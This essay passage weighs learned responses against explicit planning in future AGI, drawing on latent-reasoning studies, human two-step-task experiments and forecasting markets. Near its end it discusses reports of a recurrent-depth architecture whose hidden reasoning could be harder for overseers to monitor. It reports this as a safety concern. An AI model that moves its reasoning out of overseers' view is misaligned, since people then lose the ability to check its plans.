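Experimental models that feed a hidden state back into the network do not have the fixed depth that Millidge considered the main obstacle to internal search. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied one such model, Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its state repeatedly through the same block of four layers. They used 30 repetitions, so a calculation passed through 124 layers in total.

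Developers had trained Huginn to answer after any number of repetitions, so Cui and Ye could read its answer at every step. They gave it 260 multiple-choice questions and presented the options in 25 orders. One question stated that starfish aren't fish and asked how to classify them. The model first spread its probability over the four options, then favoured "fish", and later switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm".

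Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three steps and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32 percent of cases. In 72 percent of these backtracking cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and 52 percent ended on the correct answer. Accuracy was 34 percent higher with backtracking than without it. The model kept changing its probabilities for 54 percent more steps when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

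The model revises its preference among several candidates and takes longer when the choice is hard. It is less certain that this is search. The question supplied all four candidates, and choosing a category for starfish doesn't involve predicting the results of an action. A calculation that gradually improves a single estimate could also favour a superficial match at first and the right answer later. Cui and Ye didn't alter the hidden states to see whether the early candidates affected the final choice, so their study shows competition between answers but not that the model compares possible futures.

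Two other models, Coconut and CODI, reason by feeding their last hidden state back in as if it were the next word. Earlier researchers argued that Coconut follows many branches of a logic problem at once, in a breadth-first search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, cast doubt on this claim by stopping the hidden reasoning early. The models normally take six hidden steps, but on two sets of logic problems they almost always gave the same answer with none. Models that reasoned in text needed 47 to 98 percent of their steps to reach a stable answer.

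Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer immediately, reason in text, or reason in hidden states, so that all three methods had the same training data. On the logic problems, Coconut scored the same with immediate answers as with hidden reasoning, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The advantage that earlier work attributed to search therefore seems to come from training. The models might still search while processing the question, but they don't do so in the hidden steps.

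The hidden steps did matter on arithmetic problems. When the models answered correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could recover the expected working from the hidden states in 65 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the model. For a question about time spent on puzzles, one model's hidden states contained 30 minutes for the crosswords, 40 for the sudokus, and then the total of 70. This calculation proceeds step by step, with no alternatives to compare. The models were also very small, with at most about a billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about what larger models could learn to do with hidden reasoning.

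### Search trees in written reasoning

Reasoning models often write out possible moves and replies, which makes their search easier to examine, but this text may have little effect on the final decision. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. Players can place a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorized good moves.

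Chen and colleagues held a tournament between 27 language models and analysed 9,696 pieces of text from the 14 whose full reasoning they could read. They used GPT-5 to turn each piece into a tree of the moves and replies it mentioned, and checked a sample of these trees against ones that people had extracted.

The models that wrote larger search trees generally won more games. GPT-OSS-120B played at two levels of reasoning effort, and it searched more and won more at the higher level. Since its weights were the same at both levels, the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement.

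On average, the deepest line in a model's tree was between 1.0 and 3.5 moves long, counting both players' moves, compared with an estimated four to six for people. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once Chen and colleagues controlled for this, depth did not help predict a model's win rate. But they had only 14 models, and those that searched broadly also tended to search deeply, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit from depth.

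They then asked which parts of the tree best explained the chosen move. They scored each board with a function $h(s)$ that counts promising patterns, such as three pieces in a row. When it is the opponent's turn, their formula for the value of a position is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s'),$$

where $s'$ stands for the positions after each reply in the tree. If $\gamma$ is 1, only the results of the replies count. If $\gamma$ is 0, the player ignores the replies and judges the board as it looks immediately after its own move.

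Suppose a model considers moves A and B. The board scores 5 after A and 3 after B, but the opponent's best reply would reduce these scores to −4 and 2. A player that uses the whole tree chooses B, but any player with $\gamma$ below 0.25 chooses A, including one that ignores the replies. When Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to the models' moves, $\gamma$ was close to 0 for every model, so the models mostly chose as if they had ignored the replies they wrote down.

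This result depends on the scoring function, because the models might judge positions by features that the function leaves out. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested three models more directly, by deleting parts of the reasoning text and having each model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32 to 60 percent of turns, so the written reasoning does affect the choice. Deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move changed the decision in at most 1.2 percent of turns.

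When the researchers put back only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate effects, the model changed its decision in just 2.5 to 4.5 percent of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered this by at most another 2.1 percentage points. The deeper analysis could still have mattered if a paragraph about the move itself included a verdict that the model had reached by looking further ahead. Still, both tests suggest that these models plan explicitly, by comparing several possible moves, but mostly plan one move ahead.

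The study covers one game, and its detailed results come only from models that reveal their full reasoning, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic provide only summaries. Chen and colleagues offer several explanations for the short-sighted choices. Transformers may have trouble passing values back up a tree when the relevant parts of the text are far apart. The models may also have learned that their predictions become unreliable after a few moves, which would make it sensible to ignore the deeper ones.

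If the problem lies in training, developers may be able to correct it. Rewarding only the final result also reinforces lookahead that didn't affect the choice. Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding models specifically for using what they find deeper in the tree. Beresnev and colleagues trained models to return from dead ends that an exact checker had labelled, which shows that training can improve at least one part of search.

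## What human cognition suggests

Millidge bases his case for a mainly amortized AGI partly on human cognition. People are general intelligences who act mostly from learned responses and plan when a task is new or important. If systems under similar limits tend to develop a similar mix, the first AGI should too. In a postscript to his Conjecture post, Millidge adds that people also fall back on learned responses when they aren't concentrating or are multitasking.

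Few would dispute that people are general intelligences, since human work sets the standard for AGI. But they are only one example, and other general systems might work differently. People plausibly rely on learned responses for most of their actions. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023) describes human behaviour as consisting largely of sequences repeated with little variation, such as tying a shoelace. Most of these actions have little consequence, though, so psychologists have designed experiments to test how people decide when they have something to gain.

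### A task that separates habit from planning

In the two-step task, habit and planning can lead to different choices. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had each participant first choose between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to one screen, say a blue one, 70 percent of the time and to a pink one 30 percent. Symbol B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, and each of these pays money with a probability that drifts slowly during the experiment.

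Suppose a participant starts by valuing every symbol at 0.5. The participant picks A, lands on the pink screen, which is unusual after A, and wins money there. A habit learner raises the value of the choice that came before the reward. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a reward of 1, the new value is

$$Q(A) = 0.5 + 0.2\,(1 - 0.5) = 0.6.$$

Symbol B still has a value of 0.5, so the habit learner picks A again. A planner uses the same rule to raise the value of the winning symbol on the pink screen to 0.6, then works out where each first choice is likely to lead:

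$$Q(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53, \qquad Q(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.57.$$

The planner switches to B, because B is the more reliable way back to the pink screen.

The 17 participants used a mixture of habit and planning. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, but the effect also depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen, as planning predicts. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that takes a weighted average of the habit and planning values. For the median participant, the fitted weights were 61 percent for habit and 39 percent for planning. In the example, these weights give A a value of 0.57 and B a value of 0.53, so the median participant would probably repeat A. Only someone with a planning weight above 71 percent would prefer B.

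The result fits Millidge's picture of people as hybrids who lean towards habit, but the balance between habit and planning depends on the task. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that the original version of the task gave people little incentive to plan, so participants may have planned less than they would have if more money had depended on it.

### Planning with the wrong model

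Some of the apparent habit may come from participants who plan but misunderstand the task. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) found that people given more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little or no sign of simple habit.

In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, the researchers explain that they hadn't set out to show this. They wanted to study habits but got results that neither strategy could explain. They concluded that the participants had misunderstood the task, so they replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities with a story about physical causes and effects. To their surprise, the evidence for habit then disappeared.

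In the example above, a misunderstanding can look like habit. Suppose the participant sees A lead to the pink screen and wrongly concludes that A now usually leads there. A planner with this belief would choose A again, as a habit learner would. Hare and Feher da Silva used simulations to show that planners with incorrect models can look like a mixture of habit and planning. Conversely, a habit learner that picks up on patterns in where rewards occur can look like a planner.

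Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023), in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, repeated the experiment with the improved instructions. Planning became stronger, but rewards still had a significant direct effect on the next choice. That effect grew when conditions helped people form a strong link between a symbol and a particular response. So better instructions reduce the role of habit but don't seem to remove it.

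Castro-Rodrigues and Akam (2022) tested the other extreme by telling participants nothing about how a simplified version of the task worked. In the first session, the 67 healthy volunteers showed no significant sign of planning. By the third session, after up to 900 trials, only 10 were planning. Planning increased strongly when the researchers explained the structure of the task. Models of three kinds of planner with mistaken beliefs explained the uninstructed choices less well than the standard models did, so the apparent habit in this version of the task was probably real.

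The volunteers had learned more about the task than their choices showed. Even in the first session, they responded in 399 milliseconds on average when the usual second step appeared and 514 milliseconds when the unusual one did. They were already predicting the second step but weren't using those predictions to choose, much as some language models contain information about a coming rhyme but don't use it.

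These experiments give LeCun's view some support, because people readily plan once they have a good model of the task. But most of them got that model from an explanation in words. They were slow to build one from experience, which is how V-JEPA 2 learned. The results therefore also fit Brown's view that a system trained on language can acquire a useful world model without a separate component for it.

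### How people choose between habit and planning

Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain chooses between habit and planning by using whichever is less uncertain at the time. Habit needs many trials to produce accurate values. Planning uses limited experience more efficiently, but each step of the calculation can add errors. On this account, people should plan at first and switch to habit once the learned values become reliable.

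*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* offers a different explanation, based on the effort that planning takes. In this account, habit can replace planning once it is accurate enough that the extra information from planning isn't worth the effort, even if planning would still be more accurate. A developer makes the same kind of comparison when deciding whether a longer search is worth running.

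In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman tested whether people avoid planning because of the effort it takes. Their tasks offered the same rewards for accuracy but required different amounts of planning, and people relied more on habit when planning was harder. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that the choice between habit and planning depends on the demands of the environment.

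Neither explanation fits all the evidence. The uninstructed volunteers began with habit and a few later moved to planning, the reverse of the usual shift from planning to habit. The uncertainty explanation can account for this if they at first lacked a model they could trust. The effort explanation does not easily account for evidence that clear instructions can lead people to plan more with less mental effort. Effort may depend less on how much people plan than on how well they understand the problem.

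The main evidence on how mental load affects planning comes from experiments that add a second task. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) displayed two numbers above the first pair of symbols. After the trial, participants had to remember which side had shown the higher number, or which number had been printed larger. For 22 people on their first day, this second task lowered the weight on planning by 0.12 (95 percent interval: 0.03 to 0.21). Another 23 people practised without the second task for two days before it was added on the third. They planned about as much with it as without it.

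Millidge's statement about mental load therefore seems to hold for beginners, but practice can make planning itself nearly automatic. Economides and colleagues suggest that the brain may have found a more efficient way to do the calculation, or that keeping track of symbols and rewards may have become easier. Participants might also have planned at the end of each trial and stored the result for their next choice. In that case, some of what looks like planning at the moment of choice is the use of a stored answer.

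Practice alone may not change the balance much. In *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, Grosskurth, Bach and colleagues (2019) trained 20 people on the two-step task for 1,005 trials over five weekly sessions, without a second task, and found no substantial shift in either direction. The task's payoffs keep changing, so no single response stays correct for long, which makes the experiment a poor test of what happens to a routine that works every day.

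### What experts do

If practice simply replaced planning with habit, experts should look ahead less than beginners. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* predicts that people will look ahead less in a task whose values they have learned well, because each further step of search then provides less new information.

Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in four-in-a-row, the game that Chen and colleagues later used to test language models. Researchers can't observe which moves a person considers, so van Opheusden's team fitted a model to the moves that people made. The model scores boards by their patterns and passes the scores back up a search tree. According to Chen and colleagues, it consistently predicted human moves better than a model that judged only the board immediately after each move. The estimate that people look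 four to six moves ahead comes from this model, which also showed that planning depth increased with expertise. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that new players simulate quickly and look only a short way ahead.

The prediction and the finding may both be right, because they concern different kinds of practice. In the two-step task, a person makes the same choice hundreds of times and can learn its value. A game player keeps facing new positions, so practice has to improve something more general, such as the ability to pick out promising moves. A player who considers fewer bad moves can look further ahead with the same effort. AlphaZero's network helps its search in the same way.

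This is some of the best human evidence for a planner that relies on learned judgment. But the researchers inferred search depth from people's moves, so a player who had learned to recognize a pattern missing from the scoring rule might make the same moves as someone who had searched more deeply.

Chess under time pressure shows how much experts can do without a long search. In 2004, the psychologist Bruce Burns compared players' ratings with their results in blitz tournaments, where each player had five minutes per game. The blitz results accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in ratings, although players had less than 5 percent of the usual time. Most of the difference between strong and weak players must therefore come from fast abilities, such as recognizing patterns.

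But players can keep the same ranking even if they all play worse. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found in 2003 that 23 grandmasters made substantially more and larger blunders in rapid games than in slow ones. Like Leela's network, grandmasters play well without a long search but better with one. So the chess evidence supports Millidge if "mainly" refers to the source of a player's skill, but it supports planning if the question is what players need to play their best.

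### Reusing earlier calculations

People can also store part of a calculation and do the rest when they need an answer. Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman applied the term "amortized inference" to human reasoning in 2014. They argued that people often face related questions, so working out each answer from scratch would waste effort. For example, someone who has estimated the chance that a coughing patient has a cold could reuse that estimate when asked for the chance that the patient has a cold and will miss work.

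Gershman and Goodman tested this by asking people a complex question about probabilities, sometimes after a simpler question whose answer formed part of the complex one. When the simpler question came first, people answered the complex question faster, and their answers to the simpler question helped predict their answers to the complex one. This is good evidence that people reuse earlier answers, including mistaken ones, but remembering an answer from a few minutes ago is a much simpler form of amortization than training a network on millions of examples.

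Momennejad (2017) studied a different kind of partial storage, called the successor representation. It records how often each future situation is likely to follow from the present one. The value of a situation $s$ is then

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,r(s'),$$

where $M(s,s')$ is the expected number of future visits to $s'$, with later visits counting for less, and $r(s')$ is the reward there. The predictions in $M$ are amortized, but the person can combine them with the current rewards when making a choice.

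Suppose a commuter who relies on the successor representation has learned that one route to work usually passes a bakery. If the bakery starts giving away bread, the commuter can value the route more highly at once, because only the rewards, $r$, have changed. If roadworks divert the route away from the bakery, the learned predictions of where the route leads, $M$, are wrong, and the commuter may keep choosing the route until experience corrects them. A commuter who planned fully would adjust to both changes on hearing of them, while one who relied only on habit would have to relearn the route's value in either case. In two experiments, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted more easily to changed rewards than to changed sequences of events, as the successor representation predicts.

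Kool (2018) reviews other ways that habit and planning can work together. For example, *Retrospective model based inference guides model free credit assignment* proposes that after a choice, people sometimes use their model of the task to infer what probably caused the outcome, so that the habit system can credit the right action. Dreamer 4 likewise uses its world model to improve a learned policy.

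### Replay in the hippocampus

The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, may provide a mechanism for both learning and planning. As a rat runs along a track, particular hippocampal cells fire at particular places. When the rat later rests, the same cells can fire again in order, replaying a run of several seconds in a fraction of a second. Neuroscientists call this replay. It occurs during sleep and when the rat pauses in the middle of a task.

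Some replay runs backwards from a place where the rat has just found food. This could pass the value of the reward back to the places that led there, so the rat makes better choices next time without planning. In other cases, the sequence runs forwards from the rat's current position towards a goal. Daw and colleagues mention these forward sequences as one way the brain might simulate the results of an action before choosing it.

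Marcelo Mattar and Daw proposed in 2018 that a single rule could explain both forward and backward replay. In their theory, the brain replays the experience with the largest product of gain and need. Gain is how much the replay would improve the animal's choices at a place, and need is how often the animal expects to return there. An unexpected reward raises gain for the places just before it, which favours backward replay. When an animal is about to set off, need is high for the places ahead, which favours forward replay.

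If the theory is right, the same simulation could count as training or planning, depending on when it happens and how soon the animal uses the result. Similarly, AlphaZero uses its searches both to choose a move and to train its network. But a forward sequence doesn't prove that a rat is comparing routes, because the rat might be remembering one route or strengthening its memory of it. Nor does a representation of a later move prove that a chess network is running a search.

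### From people to machines

The weakest step in the argument from human cognition is the claim that machines will work under similar limits. Knowing why thinking hard is taxing for people would help in judging that claim, but Otto (2026) writes that cognitive neuroscience has no agreed explanation. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* treats habit as a way for an organism to save energy. Another possibility is that planning one thing keeps a person from thinking about something else.

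These explanations would have different implications for an AGI. Machines also need energy to compute, but a developer can choose to spend thousands of dollars on one question, while a human brain has to work on about 20 watts. If people are limited mainly because they can follow only one line of thought at a time, the comparison between people and machines is weaker still, because a company with enough chips can run another copy of a model on another problem.

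Machines also have advantages in speed and memory that favour planning. A person can keep only a few possibilities in mind at once, whereas a program can store millions of positions exactly and examine thousands per second. Search may therefore be worthwhile for a machine in situations where a person would rely on habit. But the advantage depends on how the system searches. Chen and colleagues' reasoning models wrote down deeper lines of play, but their choices mostly did not reflect them.

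Language models' larger training sets and copyable weights favour amortization instead. Developers train these models on thousands of times more words than a person encounters while growing up, so fewer tasks should be new to them. A company can also copy a trained network's weights, whereas each person has to practise a skill, even with a good teacher. One training run can therefore serve far more uses than one person's learning over a lifetime.

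So we can't tell from human limits alone which way the balance will shift in machines. The two reasons for habit that people and machines clearly share are limited computation and recurring tasks. The comparison between the computation needed for training and for search already accounts for both, using measurements from actual AI systems. The human evidence is consistent with that comparison but adds little to it.

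Human cognition offers more independent evidence about how a general system might combine amortization and planning. Millidge notes that the hybrid AI systems he knew used amortization in fixed ways, such as to suggest moves or estimate values for a planner. People shift between learned responses and planning as a task becomes more familiar or more demanding. A reasoning model that learns when to think longer is more like people in this respect than a program with a fixed search budget. This similarity supports Brown's design.

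Millidge similarly suggests in a footnote that people plan by repeatedly querying a world model in the neocortex, through learned loops that connect it with other brain regions. He compares this to prompting a language model to write a chain of thought. Byrnes's account of the neocortex doesn't include a separate tree-search program either. Both accounts are speculative, but if either is roughly right, humans, the only general intelligence we know of, plan using a largely learned process.

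## How uncertain the forecast is

Forecasts about the architecture of AGI are hard to compare because they are often about different questions. Two researchers could both expect "a language model that plans" and still disagree about whether programmers will write the planning procedure or whether people will be able to read the plans. Splitting the forecast into claims that people could check once the first AGI exists helps with this problem.

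### Five claims to check

| The first AGI... | How to check | Brown's view | LeCun's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a pretrained network at its core | Remove the network and see what still works | Yes | Yes, but not a language model |
| spends most of its inference compute on reasoning before it acts | Measure the computation before each answer or action | Yes, on hard tasks | Yes, on new tasks |
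| learned how to reason and doesn't follow a search program | Find out what decides which option to try next | Yes | No, engineers write the search procedure |
| reasons in text and not in hidden states | Stop it from writing and see how much ability it loses | True of the models he describes | No |
| plans with a separate world model | Look for a component that predicts the results of candidate actions | No | Yes |

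A pretrained core in near-term AGI wouldn't show whether Brown or LeCun was right, because V-JEPA 2's planner also starts from a pretrained network. They differ most clearly on the world model and on whether people should write the search procedure. In 2022, Millidge forecast a mainly amortized hybrid, which implies a pretrained core but leaves the other claims mostly open.

A complete picture of the first AGI is much less certain than its parts. For example, a forecaster might give a probability of 0.9 to a pretrained core. Then, assuming each time that the earlier parts hold, she might give 0.8 to reasoning taking most of the compute, 0.8 to that reasoning being learned, 0.6 to its being in text, and 0.8 to there being no separate world model. She considers every part more likely than not, but the probability that all five hold is only about 0.28.

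### What researchers have said

The best-known survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), received answers from 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun, who had said in February 2025 that scaling up large language models (LLMs) wouldn't be enough to reach human-level AI.

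But the survey result doesn't settle any of the five claims. A researcher who expects AGI to be a language model with some new way of learning on the job would say that scaling isn't enough. The question was also about what would work, not when. AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, and respondents may have disagreed on whether these counted as a current approach.

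The survey's questions about reasoning bear more directly on whether it will be learned. Slightly over 55 percent of the respondents, about 260 people, chose to answer them. Of these, 61.8 percent thought human-level reasoning would require at least 50 percent symbolic techniques, meaning methods such as logic solvers that work with explicit rules. The other 38.2 percent put the minimum at 25 percent or less. It's hard to know what a percentage of symbolic techniques measures, though. If a language model does nearly all the work on a proof and a symbolic program checks it, the system could be 5 percent symbolic or 50 percent, depending on how one counts.

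The same people defined reasoning fairly loosely. Only 23.7 percent said reasoning requires a formal system and solver, and 44.7 percent agreed that "Reasoning involves a search process." The models that later reached gold-medal level at the 2025 mathematics olympiad reasoned in ordinary language. This is evidence against a large role for symbolic methods, at least in competition mathematics.

LeCun has more recently emphasized the physical world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July 2026 that he considered large language models a dead end. At an event in Seoul that October, he said that language models do well at predictable sequences, such as code and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). As evidence, he pointed out that no robot can do what a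 10-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours.

How much these examples count against a language model depends on the definition of AGI. A system could do most human cognitive work without driving a car or clearing a table. The teenager's speed of learning is harder to dismiss, because an office worker also has to learn an unfamiliar job from a few examples.

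Researchers who expect AGI soon have tended to say more about timing than about design. Fortune quotes Sam Altman as saying in early 2025 that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". Timelines this short suggest an architecture similar to today's, since a developer would have little time to invent a different one and scale it up. Brown is more specific about methods, but he expects progress to come from better general reasoning and cooperation between agents as well as from larger models.

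Other people from leading companies expect that new methods will be needed. Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?*, a question on a forecasting site where people bet play money, cites two of them. Jerry Tworek said on leaving OpenAI that transformers are "pretty clearly not" the last technology that machine learning will need. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thought that one or two more breakthroughs were probably necessary, such as continual learning, in which a system keeps acquiring lasting knowledge after its release. That view would place Hassabis among the doubters in AAAI's survey, though he doesn't seem to think the remaining gap is large.

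### Forecasting questions about architecture

The most direct question is Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* Traders put the probability at 51 percent on February 1, 2026, and 44 percent on February 23. Very few people had traded, so a single small bet could have caused the change.

Even if the price were reliable, we couldn't infer from it how the first AGI will plan. Under the rules, a network is a transformer if it combines information from different positions in its input mainly through attention. A model that answers at once, a reasoning model, and a network inside a tree search could all qualify. LeCun's planner could too, because V-JEPA 2 consists of transformers.

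The answer will also be hard to judge under the rules. If a system contains several models, the question's author decides which one does most of the reasoning and planning, and that model counts. If public information doesn't settle the matter, the answer depends on how the developer markets the system. Traders faced a similar problem with Manifold's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* One asked how the market would resolve if an AGI used a language model to form plans and choose the next stage of a task, but ran inside ordinary code that defined the stages and stored its memory.

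The question that cites Tworek and Hassabis has more informative options. On May 9, 2026, its traders gave a 7 percent chance that transformers would be enough and a 50 percent chance that they would remain central but need breakthroughs, for a total of 57 percent. They gave 5 percent to a different type of large pretrained model and 38 percent to a paradigm shift, with LeCun's JEPA as the example. But only nine people had traded, and the options overlap, since a JEPA can be a transformer.

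Traders were more doubtful about robots. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?* stood at 31 percent. This agrees with LeCun's view that physical skills will require something different, but it is weak support because this market also had very few traders (eight).

The closest forecast about world models comes from an older Manifold question, *What will be true about the first AGI*. In November 2024, its traders gave a 64 percent chance that the first AGI would have an internal world model that could simulate basic physics without external tools. But Brown thinks language models already contain a world model, so the kind of system he describes might meet this condition without a separate planner.

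Forecasts of even near-term AI outcomes can differ widely. In April 2026, 129 traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* put the chance that transformer-like models will still lead most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027 at 64 percent. The previous November, 20 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* had given nearly the same outcome 98 percent. No event between the two dates obviously explains the 34-point gap. A price near 50 percent for the first AGI probably means that nobody knows, since forecasters disagree this much about a benchmark result less than two years away.

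Other well-known markets cover only when AGI will arrive or who will develop it. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 percent chance of announcing AGI in the following year, and that Manifold's traders considered AGI about equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. It also reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected an AI that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

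### How timing affects the answer

Dates still matter to a forecast about architecture, because current designs are more likely to be responsible for an AGI that arrives soon. Let $p$ be the probability that AGI arrives by 2030. Let $a$ be the probability that current designs are responsible if it does, and $b$ the probability that they are responsible if it arrives later. The overall probability for current designs is then

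$$P = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

With invented values of $p = 0.4$, $a = 0.85$ and $b = 0.4$, this comes to 0.34 + 0.24 = 0.58. Someone who agreed on $a$ and $b$ but gave AGI by 2030 only a 10 percent chance would get about 0.45. Two people could therefore disagree about the first AGI while agreeing about what current designs could achieve in each case.

There are two reasons to make $b$ lower than $a$. A long delay would be evidence that current designs lack something, and it would give researchers more time to find an alternative. When readers discussed the second reason in the comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one noted that AI companies are content to scale up for now but could all start looking for a new approach if scaling stopped working.

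The probability of AGI by 2030 also depends on whether current designs will produce it. In the example, there is a 42 percent chance that current designs don't produce AGI, and a 6 percent chance that they don't but AGI still arrives by 2030. Someone who became certain that current designs would fail should therefore lower the probability of AGI by 2030 from 40 percent to 0.06/0.42, or about 14 percent.

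The question covers only near-term AGI, so the forecast should leave out cases where AGI takes longer than ten years, which changes the result further. The table divides the later arrivals from the example into two periods without changing the total.

| Arrival | Probability | Chance that current designs are responsible | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 2031 to 2036 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
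| After 2036 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

There is a 60 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2036, and a 46 percent chance that it arrives by then and comes from current designs. If AGI does arrive by 2036, the probability that it comes from current designs is therefore 46/60, or about 77 percent rather than 58 percent.

Much of the apparent disagreement between AAAI's respondents and the AI companies could come from this difference. A professor who expects AGI in 2060 can consistently believe that scaling won't produce it and that, if AGI did arrive by 2030, it would probably be a scaled-up reasoning model. AAAI's question about scaling covers only the first belief, but the second is what matters for near-term AGI.

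### What people expected of tree search

From 2022 to 2024, there were good reasons to expect programmed search to become a standard part of language models. Millidge forecast a hybrid, and programs that combined search with a language model then did well on number puzzles (Tree of Thoughts, 2023) and math olympiad problems (AlphaProof, 2024).

But the reasoning models that followed wrote long chains of thought without a search program, and DeepSeek tried tree search but abandoned it. Programmed search remained in use where a program can check the candidates, as in AlphaEvolve. People were right to expect that language models would compute more before answering, but the expectation that a tree-search program would control that computation was mostly wrong for general-purpose systems.

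Forecasts about the type of network have done better. In January 2025, 62 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* gave an 87 percent chance that transformer-derived models would still lead language modelling that December. The leading language models at the end of 2025 were transformers. A trader on Manifold gave a plausible reason for this stability, having sold a bet against transformers after coming to think that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO.

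This record covers only a few years. But the type of network changed little in that time, while developers changed how they used it within about two years of Tree of Thoughts. It therefore seems safer to forecast that the first AGI will have a pretrained network at its core than to forecast how that network will reason.

### How far immediate answers might improve

Models could become good enough at answering in a single pass to make long reasoning less necessary. *Think Fast* projects that the 50 percent time horizon for answers without a chain of thought will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The doubling time behind these figures is very uncertain. If the horizon is 7 minutes in 2028, the slow end of the doubling time's 95 percent interval gives about 15 minutes in 2030, and the fast end gives almost two and a half hours. The true range is wider because the 2028 value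 is also uncertain.

Even the fast projection falls well short of a working day. A system could cover the day with a series of immediate answers, but at 25 minutes each it would need about 20. If each succeeded half the time and the system couldn't notice and correct its failures, it would complete the series about once in a million attempts. Shorter steps with a higher success rate would help, as would tests that reveal mistakes. The projection still suggests that an AGI built by 2030 would need more than immediate answers for long tasks.

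The projection also assumes that the trend will continue. Past models would be a poor guide if developers built networks that repeat their layers before producing each token.

### Reasoning in hidden states

OpenAI may already have made this change. In September 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) discussed a report in The Information that the company had built its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of the same report, which calls the technique "recurrent depth". The experimental model Huginn works similarly, by passing its state repeatedly through the same layers. Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

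These accounts are all based on one news report, but a later OpenAI study is consistent with them. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI compared its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that the newer ones can more often solve hard tasks without writing out their intermediate steps in detail. OpenAI attributed the change partly to greater ability, and partly to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation.

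If the report is right, the claim that the first AGI will reason in text is less secure than it was a year ago. But a model can use recurrent depth and still reason in text. If it passes each token through its layers four times and also writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the repetition multiplies the number of consecutive steps by 4, while the writing multiplies it by up to 10,000. The text would still account for most of the calculation's length, although more of the important comparisons might happen between one token and the next.

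Reasoning would also still be learned with recurrent depth, because nobody writes a search procedure for the repeated layers to follow. A shift to recurrent depth would therefore count against readable reasoning without helping the case for programmed search. It would support Brown's general position, but make it harder to check an AGI's plans by reading them.

### Continual learning, planners and spending

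Continual learning could make AGI rely more on amortized computation, because a system that stored what it learned from each job in its weights wouldn't need to reason through the same problem again. On Astral Codex Ten, one reader cited an argument by Steven Byrnes that nobody can turn a system that learned by imitation into a true continual learner. Another replied that language models already learn by reinforcement as well as by imitation, and that the real obstacle may be economic. AI companies release a new model every few months, so a business that had let its own copy learn on the job would have to start over with each upgrade.

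If Byrnes's objection is correct, current designs are less likely to become AGI with modest additions. If the economic explanation is correct, companies could add continual learning once customers were willing to pay for it. Both explanations come from readers' comments, which include no test that would decide between them.

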